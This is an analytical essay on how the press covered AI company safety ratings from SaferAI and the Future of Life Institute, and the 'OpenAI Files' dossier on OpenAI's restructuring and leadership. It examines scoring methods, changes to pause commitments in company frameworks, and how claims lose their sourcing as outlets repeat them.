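
Anthropic's decline is harder to explain, because the new governance dimension raised its score. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) shows that SaferAI gave Anthropic 48% for governance, by far its highest score among the dimensions on the institute's sheets. Without governance, Anthropic's total would have been about 31%.

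The policy change that TIME reported probably doesn't explain most of the decline either. On SaferAI's July sheet for risk analysis, the criteria on thresholds for protecting models from theft are worth 1.7 points of the overall 100. The change could also have lowered Anthropic's score for its planned security measures, so the full effect may be larger, but insider threats are only one part of security. SaferAI's 2024 score also didn't yet account for an update that Anthropic had made to its policy that autumn. The nine-point decline therefore combines the effects of at least two policy revisions and a new scoring method. Separating them would require applying the 2025 criteria to the old policy, and SaferAI doesn't appear to have published such a calculation.

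Even that calculation wouldn't show whether Anthropic had become less careful, because SaferAI's 2025 edition measures what companies promise to do. The 2024 edition was less rigorous but a little more informative about conduct, since it drew on system cards and research papers, which describe things a company has done.

The reported improvements are just as doubtful. xAI had the largest gain of any company, from 0% to 18%. Some of that was a real change, since it had published a framework where before it had almost nothing. But the framework was a draft that didn't apply to any model then available. About 5 of the 18 points came from the criteria on stating how much risk the company would accept.

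SaferAI called Mistral's risk management "very weak" in 2024. In 2025 it rated only companies that had published a framework, so it left out Mistral, which hadn't. A company could now avoid a bad score by breaking its promise to publish. Reporters who covered only the new ranking had no reason to notice this weakness, which change logs share.

### Rescoring under a fixed method, and 2026

Stelling and colleagues rescored the companies in a paper first published in December 2025, and committed to keeping the method fixed from then on. They used the same criteria and four dimensions as in July, so the last two columns of the table are much easier to compare than the first two. The totals barely moved, but some of the underlying scores changed a lot.

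The paper reports that only xAI and Google DeepMind changed their frameworks while the researchers were working. Yet Meta's score for risk identification fell from 33% in July to 23%, and its score for risk analysis fell from 36% to 27%. If Meta's text was the same, the raters must have judged it differently. This may have happened because, according to the paper, the researchers reviewed the other companies' scores for consistency whenever one company updated its framework. That is sensible, but it means a dimension score can move by ten points without the company doing anything. The paper also gives OpenAI 35% for governance in its results section and 39% in its discussion.

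A reporter should therefore not treat a gap of one or two points as meaningful. The gap between Meta and Google DeepMind, which Semafor described as a leapfrog, was two points in July and one in December. AI Lab Watch, which assessed much more than frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 21% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues argue that the two rankings complement each other because they measure different things. This is right, but it also means that reporters can't use either ranking to show which company is safer without further explanation.

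The scores for single criteria are more useful than the totals, because the researchers tie each one to a passage. Google DeepMind's total stayed at 20% after it replaced version 2.0 of its framework with version 3.0, even though the paper lists several commitments that the new version weakened. The old version defined one danger as AI substantially speeding up AI research, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020–2024, while the new one refers to "historical rates" and gives no number. The new version also allows the company to justify releasing a model by arguing that the model adds little risk beyond what competitors' models already pose, and it replaces the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Any of these changes would make a better story than a drop of two points, and a reporter could check each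 one by comparing two documents.

G42 has the third-highest total in the paper, 24%. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which the paper discloses in its notes. A company that takes advice from a rater will naturally include what the rater looks for, so SaferAI's involvement doesn't prove bias. But a reporter who wrote that G42 had scored higher than Meta and Google DeepMind would need to mention that involvement in the same sentence.

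News coverage of SaferAI's ratings seems to have stopped in 2026. When Axios reported on safety ratings that July, it covered the Future of Life Institute's index. SaferAI kept its ratings site online, under the menu label "Tracker" by September, and continued to work on the problem it had put first in 2024. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop of 22 experts to set out what rigorous numerical estimates of AI risk would require.

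Reporters who find the December figures need to check which policy each one refers to. Anthropic's 34% is for the May 2025 version of its policy. In February 2026 the company replaced that version with the one that dropped its promise to pause, and a note in the paper says the scores don't reflect the change.

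## The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's index stayed in the news longer than SaferAI's ratings, probably because letter grades suit headlines. When the first edition came out in December 2024, the institute's Max Tegmark said its purpose was "not to shame anybody", according to an IEEE Spectrum story quoted in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. In its summary of the July 2026 edition, the institute described the aim as "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards". The second description is more candid, and it implies that press coverage is part of how the index works.

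### How a company gets its grade

The Future of Life Institute chooses what to assess and which companies to include. The July 2026 edition groups 37 indicators into six domains. One indicator is whether a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its models. To select companies, the institute says it started from a public leaderboard of AI models, required at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia, and kept DeepSeek for one more edition although it had no model in the top ten at the time. Mistral was probably included because of the regional rule. If so, its last place is less surprising than the institute's summary suggests, since the other companies were chosen mainly for having the most capable models.

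Staff then collect evidence on each company for each indicator from system cards, research papers, company policies, test results and news reports. They also survey the companies. The 2026 survey had 35 questions, including 16 on whistleblowing policies and others on subjects such as outside testing and the use of new models inside the company. The staff put everything into grading sheets. The sheet on technical safety research, for example, counts relevant publications since 2023 but doesn't specify how many are needed for each grade. It lists 46 for Anthropic, 40 for Google DeepMind, 28 for OpenAI, and none for xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral.

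A panel of outside experts makes that decision. The 2026 panel had seven members, including Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance centre at Oxford and was the only new member. Each reviewer graded the domains closest to their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator within a domain. The institute gave them a short description of each grade but no formula.

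The reviewers used this freedom when they graded safety frameworks. On the institute's scale, an F in this category means "No credible framework". DeepSeek, Mistral, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai all had no published framework. DeepSeek and Mistral got an F, but Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai got a D- because the reviewers gave them some credit for having dedicated safety teams.

The institute averages the reviewers' grades to get a score for each domain, then averages the six domain scores. The table shows Anthropic's grades from July 2026, converted to points on the American scale that the institute uses.

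| Domain | Indicators | What the panel considers | Anthropic's grade | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, by the company and by outsiders | C+ | 2.3 |
| Current harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, privacy, incidents, military use | B- | 2.7 |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | How the published framework identifies, measures, treats and governs risk | B- | 2.7 |
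| Existential safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds humans | D+ | 1.3 |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Company structure and protection of whistleblowers | B | 3.0 |
| Information sharing | 10 | Disclosure of technical details and risks, voluntary commitments, lobbying | B+ | 3.3 |
| Average | | | | 2.55 |

Anthropic's published score is 2.66, not the 2.55 its domain letter grades average to, because the institute averages the exact domain scores, while the letters round them down. The overall grade is also rounded down, so Anthropic got a C+ (2.3) even though its score is much closer to a B- (2.7).

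Some of the most quotable results therefore depend on tiny differences. "No company scored above a C+" was true by 0.04 points, and xAI failed by 0.05. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C because its score went from 2.31 to 2.28. If all seven reviewers graded a domain, a single reviewer giving OpenAI a B instead of a C there would have raised its overall score by about 0.024, probably enough to keep the C+. With fewer reviewers, each one would have had more influence.

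The panel controls the grades and the weight of each indicator within a domain. The institute controls nearly everything else, including the indicators, the companies, the evidence, the choice of reviewers and the equal weighting of the six domains. It also writes the key findings and decides which of the reviewers' remarks to quote. Reporters usually attribute the results to independent experts, which is accurate for the grades but less so for the key findings.

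### Four editions

The Future of Life Institute added one company in each new edition. At the start of December 2026, its homepage still listed the summer edition as current.

| Edition | Companies | Highest overall grade | Lowest overall grade | Method and changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Six: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu (now Z.ai) | Anthropic, C | Meta, F | First edition |
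| Summer 2025 | Seven: DeepSeek added | Anthropic, C+ (2.64) | DeepSeek, F (0.37) | Assessment of safety frameworks taken from SaferAI |
| Winter 2025 | Eight: Alibaba Cloud added | Anthropic, C+ (2.67) | Alibaba Cloud, D- (0.98) | 35 indicators |
| Summer 2026 | Nine: Mistral added | Anthropic, C+ (2.66) | Mistral, F (0.33) | Seven reviewers; new indicators on incidents and military use; survey asks about outside testers' ties to companies; evidence set beside US state laws |

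The institute says it keeps the indicators largely stable so that readers can follow companies over time, but the grading can still vary. DeepSeek's score went from 0.37 to 1.02 and back down to 0.47 within a year, and the company's safety practices are unlikely to have improved and deteriorated that quickly.

The risk assessment domain gives better evidence of a shift because it had six indicators in both of the last two editions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) gave Anthropic and OpenAI a B in this domain. Both got a C+ in summer 2026, and grades fell at six of the eight companies that appeared in both editions. Even so, the institute reported that OpenAI "now leads" the domain because of a broader set of tests. The companies may have done less testing relative to what their newer models required, or the reviewers may have become stricter. The institute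 doesn't distinguish between these explanations, so a reporter shouldn't treat a lower grade as proof that a company did something worse than before.

### What five outlets did with the grades

Three of the stories compared here cover the July 2026 edition: the Axios report already mentioned, AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026), and WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), a written summary of an item on the public radio programme Here & Now. The other two cover the winter 2025 edition. Kulp (2025) wrote *It's 'kind of jarring'* for the business newsletter Tech Brew, and Fortune also ran it. The Independent published *'Most harmful' AI revealed in new safety study*.

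| Outlet | Headline claim | Company replies | Other voices | Level of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios | Companies are retreating from safety pledges | Mistral | Tegmark; Russell and the UN secretary-general, both speaking about AI in general | 1 on Mistral's grade, 0 on the pledges |
| AFP | The global industry falls short on safety | Mistral | Tegmark | 1 on Mistral's grade, 0 on the rest |
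| WBUR | Companies left to police themselves weaken their commitments | None | An Axios correspondent | 0 |
| Kulp, for Tech Brew and Fortune | Meta, DeepSeek and xAI got some of the worst grades possible | None | Tegmark | 0 |
| The Independent | The study reveals the "most harmful" AI | OpenAI and Google; five other companies asked | Russell | 1 |

None of the five outlets visibly consulted a company's documents or asked an expert outside the institute and its panel whether the grades were right. The Independent quotes Russell, one of the graders, demanding proof that companies can keep the annual risk of losing control to one in a hundred million, but it introduces him only as a Berkeley professor, so readers could take him for an outside expert. Axios told its readers the most about who was doing the grading. It reported that Russell was on the panel, that the institute has long advocated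 aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several panel members share its concerns.

The Independent's headline is the worst of the group. It puts "most harmful" in quotation marks, but the phrase appears nowhere in the article, which doesn't identify the AI it refers to. The index doesn't rank companies by the harm they do. It has a domain for current harms, in which xAI got the lowest grade that winter, but the article is mostly about existential risk. The headline on Kulp's story has the opposite problem. It calls the whole publication "an existential safety index", but existential safety is one of six domains.

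Kulp relied entirely on Tegmark for comment. The word "jarring" in the headline was Tegmark's description of the reviewers' reaction. He also compared AI companies at length to sandwich shops, which have to pass a health inspection before they open. A Euronews story, Davies (2025), had already used the comparison in its headline, *AI 'less regulated than sandwiches'*. Both stories presented the comparison alongside the grades, although it is an argument for regulation and not a finding of the panel.

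Headlines can also change what an index appears to measure. Davies reported that companies were failing to meet their own safety commitments. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025) instead judged the same companies against outside standards. The story quoted the phrase "emerging global standards", but the headline omitted "emerging", so a reader could think that the companies had broken settled rules.

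AFP misreported the ranking. Its story, as run by the South African broadcaster eNCA, puts DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth, but the index has Z.ai fifth and DeepSeek eighth. An editor could have caught the error without opening the index, because the story had already said that xAI, in seventh place, was just ahead of DeepSeek and Mistral.

A summary of ZDNET's 2025 story also gives the top grades in a different order from other reports. Both 2025 editions of the index put Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Google DeepMind third. In the summer edition, they got a C+, a C and a C- respectively. In the winter edition, Anthropic and OpenAI both got a C+, with 2.67 and 2.31 points, and Google DeepMind got a C with 2.08. Any other order is wrong, though the mistake may be in the summary rather than in ZDNET's story. The institute's 2026 report is inconsistent, giving OpenAI a C in the table of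 results and a C+ in the sentence above it. OpenAI's 2.28 points are a C on the institute's scale, and Axios reported that grade.

A month later, the trade publication eWeek ran *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), which warned more directly than any of the other stories that the scores don't certify how safely individual models perform in use.

### Did the companies weaken their commitments?

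Axios and WBUR both led with the claim that companies had weakened their commitments. Axios said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated promises to pause development if their systems approached certain danger thresholds. Because this claim is about documents, a reporter can check it like an entry in a change log. The Future of Life Institute's grading sheets include the relevant wording.

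| Company | Earlier policy | Later policy |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: commits to pausing whenever its safety procedures can't keep up with its models | 2026: delays as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| OpenAI | Earlier version: may release only models with a risk score of "medium" or below after safeguards | April 2025: halts development of a model at the "Critical" level until it has specified safeguards, but may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a risky system without comparable ones |
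| Google DeepMind | Version 1.0: "would put on hold" deployment or development; version 2.0: its response "may involve" doing so | Versions 3.0 and 3.1: no such commitment |
| Meta | Previous version: "Stop" at the critical threshold, "Do not release" at the high one | April 2026: "Develop with Mitigations" and "Deploy with mitigations" |

The evidence is strong for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Google DeepMind is a particularly clear example, since it changed "would" to "may" and then removed the statement. In its current framework, the company still says that it releases a model only after deciding that the remaining risk is acceptable, but it no longer says that it will stop.

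The case against OpenAI is weaker. The sheet compares an old rule about releasing models with a newer rule about developing them, and the newer rule does contain a promise to halt. The clause about competitors does loosen the policy, but it dates from April 2025, before the previous two editions of the index, so it was not new in July 2026.

Neither Axios nor WBUR quotes or names any of these documents or includes a reply about them from the four companies. Both stories are at level 0 on their main claim. They are also less independent than they look, because the guest on Here & Now was Ina Fried, Axios's chief technology correspondent. WBUR's summary says that companies had "quietly" backed away from safety protocols. This is wrong about Anthropic, since Jared Kaplan had publicly explained the company's change in February.

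Axios reported the panel's harshest remark, which was that the changes had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. The institute's key findings also attribute this view to "reviewers", but the detailed discussion of safety frameworks in the full index attributes it to one reviewer, who was writing about Anthropic's retreat in particular. Other reviewers may have agreed, but the report doesn't quote them saying so.

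Two of the companies that the institute accused of weakening their promises got better grades for their safety frameworks between winter 2025 and summer 2026. Anthropic rose from C+ to B- and Meta from D+ to C-, probably because their new documents are more detailed. Anthropic promised a third-party review, about once a year, of whether it had followed its own procedures, and Meta added loss of control to the risks it covers. A company can therefore remove its firmest promise and still get a better grade for the document that contained it. None of the July stories mentioned this, although it complicates the headline.

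### Objections and the institute's answers

Critics can argue that a rating like this rewards companies for talking about safety. The grades partly support this, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got its best grade in information sharing. Without that domain, Anthropic would keep its C+ and OpenAI its C, while Google DeepMind would drop to C-, and their order would stay the same. This doesn't answer the objection, though, because the panel also relies on published documents in most other domains.

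The Future of Life Institute concedes that this dependence on disclosure makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. It says it chose indicators on which public evidence shows meaningful differences, and that it judges companies on results instead of promises in the current harms domain. Conduct does affect some grades. Reviewers criticised xAI over reports that people used its Grok model to make sexual images of minors, and xAI got an F for current harms. They also marked Meta down, despite its reasonable whistleblowing policy, for enforcing an agreement that stopped someone from criticising the company. Reviewers can only mark companies down for conduct that has become public, so a company that keeps its failures secret has an advantage.

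Not answering the survey can also lower a company's grade, because companies can use it to share information that isn't public. Google DeepMind, for instance, used it to share its internal whistleblowing policy. A company with the same unpublished policy that ignored the survey would have got no credit for the policy. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI didn't respond in 2026, and they took four of the bottom five places. Z.ai, which did respond, took the other.

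Meta and xAI show how hard the effect is to measure. Kulp reported that in winter 2025 Meta was the only American company that hadn't answered the survey. By summer 2026 Meta had answered and xAI had stopped. Meta rose from sixth to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The survey may have contributed, but Meta had also published a fuller framework, and xAI had faced the scandal over Grok's images.

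The institute says in its defence that it searches for public evidence in the same way for every company and uses the survey to fill gaps. Tegmark told AFP that it had contacted Mistral "many, many times". He presented the response rate to Axios as a success, because hardly any companies had shown interest at first. The institute's defence is a fair answer to a company that ignored the questions and then complains of missing evidence, but it doesn't help readers tell whether a low grade reflects bad practice or an unanswered survey.

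The institute has a weaker case for two of the indicators in the information sharing domain. One is whether a company answered the institute's own survey, and the other is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. If reviewers weighted all ten indicators in the domain equally, these two would determine about 3% of the overall score, so they can't explain Anthropic's lead or Mistral's failure. But the institute is still grading companies partly on whether they cooperate with it and support its campaign. Kulp mentioned the statement without saying that the index counted it, and Axios, AFP and The Independent mentioned neither indicator.

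Another dispute is over how much weight the index gives existential risk. The existential safety domain has four of the 37 indicators but counts for a sixth of the overall score, and no company got more than a D+ in it. Without it, Anthropic would have a B- and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind would stay at C, and the top four would keep their order. The weighting therefore makes the industry look worse but has little effect on which companies rank highest. Two other domains, risk assessment and safety frameworks, also deal mostly with severe risks, so such risks account for more than a sixth of the overall score.

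Some AI researchers think this emphasis distracts from current harm. In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf argued that Anthropic's safety policy had always focused too much on possible future catastrophes and too little on the harm current systems can do, including through ordinary chatbot errors. Her argument was about Anthropic's policy, but it would also apply to the index. One of the index's own reviewers made a similar criticism, calling the prevailing focus of companies' risk assessments "out of touch with the reality of risks (including death)".

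The institute answers that companies are trying to build AI that exceeds human abilities, that leading researchers consider planning for it urgent, and that the main governance frameworks don't explicitly address it. It accepts that its "current harms" domain probably understates real harm, and partly for that reason it added indicators on incidents and military use in 2026. The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all reversed earlier bans on military work, but that reviewers explicitly weighed the subject only for Anthropic. When AFP reported the panel's criticism of Anthropic's "questionable military engagements", readers couldn't know that the reviewers hadn't explicitly considered its competitors' military work.

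Mistral's complaint that the index penalises open models is partly right. One indicator measures whether a company prevents customers from removing a model's safeguards by retraining it, which is very hard once anyone can download the model. But Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai also release open models, and both ranked above xAI. Openness also doesn't explain why Mistral had not published the safety framework it had promised.

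## The OpenAI Files

The Future of Life Institute applies the same indicators to nine companies, while the OpenAI Files collects what the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project could find against OpenAI alone. The two groups released it on June 18, 2025, while OpenAI was trying to change its legal structure and the attorneys general of California and Delaware could still object.

### What the dossier contains

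*The ‘OpenAI Files’ will help you understand how Sam Altman’s company works*, Field's article in The Verge on the day of the release, describes the dossier as a website of more than 50 pages and over 10,000 words, with charts. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project had spent about a year collecting information on OpenAI and the last month turning it into a report. The two groups sorted material from their 200-odd sources under four themes.

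The first theme is restructuring. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human work, benefits humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary and capped investors' returns at 100 times their investment, so that the rest would go to humanity. By 2025 it planned to drop the cap and turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests against a public purpose. *The OpenAI Files* (2025) concedes that the nonprofit would keep control "in some limited sense", but argues that its board might lack the authority to hold the company to its mission.

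The second theme is the integrity of the chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI's board fired him in November 2023, but he returned within a week. The third is transparency and safety, including exit agreements under which former employees could lose shares worth millions of dollars if they criticised OpenAI. The fourth is conflicts of interest, mainly what Altman and the board members stand to gain from OpenAI's success and its deals with other companies.

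Of the demands on the front page, only the demand to keep the profit caps is specific. The others are that OpenAI should make decisions carefully, vet its leaders for integrity and conflicts of interest, and share the benefits of AI widely. It would be hard to tell later whether the company had met these general demands.

### Four kinds of material

The front page lists eight dated items with sources. Three of the sources are primary documents: two OpenAI announcements and a post on X by Jan Leike, who had helped lead the company's research on keeping very capable AI under control. The other five are earlier articles from Vox, The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Atlantic, which published two of them. The dossier also contains the compilers' own estimates and former employees' testimony.

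| Material | Example | What a reporter can check |
|---|---|---|
| Primary documents | OpenAI's 2019 announcement that its mission would come "ahead of generating returns for investors" | The wording and the date, in minutes |
| Earlier journalism | Vox's 2024 report on the exit agreements | That Vox published it; confirming it takes a copy of the agreement or people who signed it |
| The compilers' estimates | Altman's investments; diagrams of OpenAI's corporate structure | The evidence for each entry, but probably not whether the list is complete |
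| Testimony | Former employees' accounts of working at OpenAI | Public statements easily, private conversations hardly at all |

The OpenAI Files sets the 2019 announcement beside one from December 2024, under the labels "Then" and "Now". The comparison is effective, but the second document was almost six months old at publication. In May 2025 OpenAI had dropped its plan for an independent for-profit company and said that the nonprofit would stay in control. The comparison is still fair, because the passage under "Now" describes the conversion to a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares, which OpenAI still planned. The reversal is mentioned elsewhere on the page, but a reporter who copied only the two quotations would miss it.

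Field described the list of Altman's investments and the corporate diagrams as the nonprofits' "best guess". The list includes the fusion company Helion Energy, the payments company Stripe and the drug developer Retro Biosciences. Journalists had already reported on Altman's holdings, and Quartz had repeated a Wall Street Journal estimate that they were worth at least $2.8 billion. Better evidence came in 2026 from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a later compilation, cites reports on the case that put Altman's stakes in companies doing business with OpenAI at over $2 billion. The largest, at about $1.7 billion, was in Helion, which the nonprofits had listed.

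The amount of testimony is hard to judge. The Tech Oversight Project's press release advertised "testimonies from dozens of ex-employees", but the front page refers to "dozens of reports from former employees", and one person could account for several reports. The front page's section of voices from inside OpenAI consists of a Washington Post story and quotations from Leike, former technology chief Mira Murati, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist. Only Leike's quotation comes directly from the speaker.

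The page gives these three people's old jobs and the dates they left, but not what they did next. Leike joined Anthropic, and Murati and Sutskever each founded an AI company. The compilers state that they received no support from any OpenAI competitor, but their three named witnesses had all joined or founded one. Readers ought to know this, though it is hardly suspicious, since people who leave an AI company in protest mostly find work at another.

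### Public information and confidential conversations

In June, Field wrote that Johnston had been collecting "public information". Four months later, in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, Field (2025) reported that the source material included confidential conversations with former employees and others close to the company. The article covered OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics, and Field mentioned the conversations to explain why Johnston didn't want to hand over his records. She didn't mention that The Verge had described the material differently in June. The dossier's front page is also inconsistent, referring to "documented concerns" at the top and "publicly documented concerns" at the bottom.

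Both descriptions could be accurate. Johnston may have used the conversations only to learn which public documents to look for, in which case a reporter can ignore the conversations and check the documents. Every dated item on the front page has a public source. But if some claims depend on what people told him privately, outsiders can't check them, and a reporter may not be able to tell which claims they are.

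Confidential sources also make it harder to count witnesses. Suppose a former employee spoke anonymously to The Washington Post in 2023 and then to Johnston in 2025. Johnston might reasonably feel surer of the Post's story and give it more prominence. But both accounts would come from the same witness, and readers couldn't know that.

Newspapers have the same problem, and partly deal with it by telling readers which statements come from anonymous sources and how those sources would know. Without naming anyone, Johnston could have marked the claims that depended on private conversations. A reporter could also have asked him in June whether there were any such claims.

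### One remark, many repetitions

The dossier's most quotable line comes from Sutskever, who said he didn't think Altman was "the guy who should have the finger on the button for AGI". He made the remark in 2023, but most readers of the June coverage saw it in a news story that drew on the dossier, which had taken it from a magazine article.

| Date | Where the remark appeared | Source given |
|---|---|---|
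| May 15, 2025 | An article by Karen Hao in The Atlantic | Hao's own reporting |
| June 18, 2025 | The OpenAI Files | The Atlantic, with a link |
| June 2025 | A TechCrunch story | None; Sutskever "reportedly" said it |
| June 20, 2025 | A Fortune story | Hao's article |
| June 20, 2025 | A Republic World story | None; ChatGPT included it in a list of warnings |

All the later versions of the remark appear to depend on Hao, though someone who saw all five could think it was very well established. The website of NASCUS, an association of American credit union regulators, also has a copy of the TechCrunch story, *The ‘OpenAI Files’ Push for Oversight in the Race to AGI*.

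The same thing can happen within one careful story. Nolan's (2025) Fortune story, *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, cites five named critics of Altman or the company: Murati, Sutskever, Leike, and Dario and Daniela Amodei, who left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic. Leike's criticism comes from his post on X. The other four criticisms come from Hao, two from her article and two from her book, *Empire of AI*. Nolan clearly states the source each time. Hao may well be right about all four, but the story has fewer independent sources than critics.

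In 2026 the New Yorker published a long investigation of Altman. *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, a summary of it, reports that Sutskever made the remark about the button to a board member. This is better evidence than another copy of Hao's article, because a second newsroom did its own reporting, but it would add little if the same board member had told both publications.

Claims can also lose their attribution as they are repeated. In June 2024 The New York Times reported that a group of insiders had complained of "what they say is a culture of recklessness and secrecy". The OpenAI Files used "A Culture of Recklessness and Secrecy" as a heading, without "what they say", though it linked to the Times story below. A year after that story, TechCrunch reported that the Files highlighted a "culture of recklessness", which presented the insiders' complaint as a finding.

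Another much-repeated claim is that senior employees at Loopt, Altman's first start-up, twice asked its board to fire him. In May 2024 The Verge's *OpenAI Helen Toner explains why Sam Altman was fired* reported that Toner had brought it up. Listeners could easily have taken her for a witness because she had been on the OpenAI board that fired him, but she was referring to what she called "some of the reporting". Slashdot's *Omissions, Deceptions, Lying. The New Yorker Asks* quotes the New Yorker's version, which credits the finding to Altman's biographer Keach Hagey. Gizmodo then presented it as a finding of the New Yorker's investigation. A reader could count Toner, Hagey and the New Yorker as three separate sources, when Toner and the New Yorker were both passing on other people's work.

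TechCrunch probably made a worse mistake with this story. It reported that senior employees had tried to oust Altman from OpenAI in 2023 over "deceptive and chaotic behavior". Senior employees at OpenAI had complained about him, but the board removed him. An attempt by senior employees to remove him fits Loopt much better. If TechCrunch confused the two companies, it applied an old accusation about a small start-up to one of the most important AI companies in the world.

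### How the press covered it in June 2025

Field and Nolan both told readers that news organisations had already published much of the material in the Files. This was the most useful detail a short news article could include, because it warned readers not to count the Files as evidence beyond the articles they had already read.

Other descriptions made the material seem more secret. The Decoder's *New platform calls for more transparency in OpenAI's AI development* described the website as a compilation of "internal documents" and criticism. The newsletter AI Exec's *The truth behind OpenAI* went further with its subtitle, "Leaked docs reveal everything". Some of the documents, such as the exit agreement that Vox saw, may well have been internal once, but by June 2025 they had been in the news for a year. In Pakistan, The Express Tribune's *OpenAI files reveal profit shift, leadership concerns,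 and safety failures* described "a new investigative report" based on a year-long investigation. The Tech Oversight Project's press release had also used the word "investigative", which is a generous description because the year was spent collecting mostly published information.

The Indian outlet Republic World ran two stories within an hour. The first, *What Are OpenAI Files Alleging Wrongdoing by Sam Altman* (2025), repeats the findings on the website's front page and mostly attributes them. For the second, *OpenAI Files Reveal Power Struggles, Investor Pressure, and Broken Promises* (2025), the outlet asked ChatGPT to summarise the website because it was more than 10,000 words long. It told readers that it had done so and that ChatGPT is a product of OpenAI, the subject of the dossier.

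ChatGPT's summary criticised OpenAI but got quotations wrong. Leike had written that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", but the summary quotes him as saying "OpenAI prioritises flashy products over safety." It also combines Murati's remark with "claims of abuse and chaos", which the dossier's front page attributes to unnamed senior employees in the Washington Post story. The board fired Altman and then lost the fight over whether he would come back, but the summary says it tried to fire him and failed. A reporter could have corrected the quotations by checking the front page.

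The summary also includes ChatGPT's claim that OpenAI had quietly changed its rules so that the profit caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap would double in about four years and be about six times as high after ten, making it a much weaker limit even if OpenAI had kept it. Republic World gives no source for the claim, so its readers couldn't tell whether it came from a document, a news report or a chatbot's mistake.

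| Story | Description of the material | OpenAI's response | Level of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field, The Verge | Public information, much of it already covered | Declined to comment | 1 |
| Nolan, Fortune | Much of it already reported | Did not respond | 1, and close to 2 on the quotations |
| TechCrunch, as reposted by NASCUS | An archival project | None | 0 |
| The Decoder | Internal documents and criticism | None | 0 |
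| Republic World, first story | Public information, including testimony and media reports | None | 0 |
| Republic World, ChatGPT story | More than a year of research and public information | None | 0 |

Nolan comes closest to level 2 because she names the article, the book and the post that the quotations come from. But the Atlantic article proves only that the magazine printed the remark. To verify it, she would have had to ask Sutskever or someone who heard it. None of the six stories includes such a check, and none quotes an outside expert, such as a law professor, on the legal question of whether the restructuring would weaken the nonprofit.

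OpenAI didn't dispute any particular item in these stories. That doesn't show that the items were right, since a company negotiating over its structure has good reasons to say nothing.

TechCrunch also repeated some of the compilers' interpretation. The compilers write on the front page that OpenAI "has admitted" changing its structure "to appease investors". TechCrunch wrote, without attribution, that the company was "admitting that it has made such changes to appease investors". Investors did want the change, but "admitted" and "appease" make it sound as if OpenAI was confessing to wrongdoing when it met an ordinary demand for shares. Republic World was more careful in its first story and attributed the claim to the report.

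### An archive and an accusation

Johnston told The Verge that the Files were "an archival project" and that he was "asking the reader to draw their own conclusions". In the same day's press release, however, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the research showed that Altman had "repeatedly lied" to the board, was guilty of self-dealing and wouldn't put money into making products safe.

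Haworth's description of the dossier is more accurate. The front page calls OpenAI's restructuring a "final unmasking", after which the company can't keep up the myth it was founded on, and ends with a list of demands. An archivist would do neither. Johnston was right that he had given readers many documents with links to the originals, which lets them disagree with him. But the compilers chose the documents to support their case, and the front page includes no response from Altman to the charges against him.

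Her three charges also differ in strength. The evidence for the first has grown since. According to Gizmodo, the New Yorker reported that after secret memos from Sutskever, the board compiled about seventy pages of evidence of a "consistent pattern" of lying by Altman, including about safety procedures. The accusers were trying to remove him, though they were also the people he had allegedly lied to. OpenAI commissioned an outside investigation after Altman's return, which might have settled the matter, but Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI #16*, a close reading of the New Yorker's story, that it never produced a public report. Altman responded in a blog post, quoted by Slashdot, that he was "not proud of being conflict-averse" and had handled the conflict with the board badly, but he didn't concede there that he had lied.

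Self-dealing means using a position of trust to benefit oneself. Altman's stakes in OpenAI's business partners make self-dealing possible, but whether it happened depends on his role in the deals and what the board knew. The third charge is an overstatement. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on how to control superhuman AI. The New Yorker found that the team got about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew. If so, OpenAI badly broke its promise, but it still invested something, and the team studied future systems rather than product safety.

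A reporter who quotes "repeatedly lied" from the press release should attribute it to Haworth, not to the OpenAI Files. Quoting only Johnston's remark about an archive would be no better, because readers wouldn't know they were seeing one side's case.

### Who used the dossier later

OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, under agreements with the two attorneys general. The nonprofit kept control of the new company, but investors got ordinary shares, without the profit caps that The OpenAI Files had recommended keeping.

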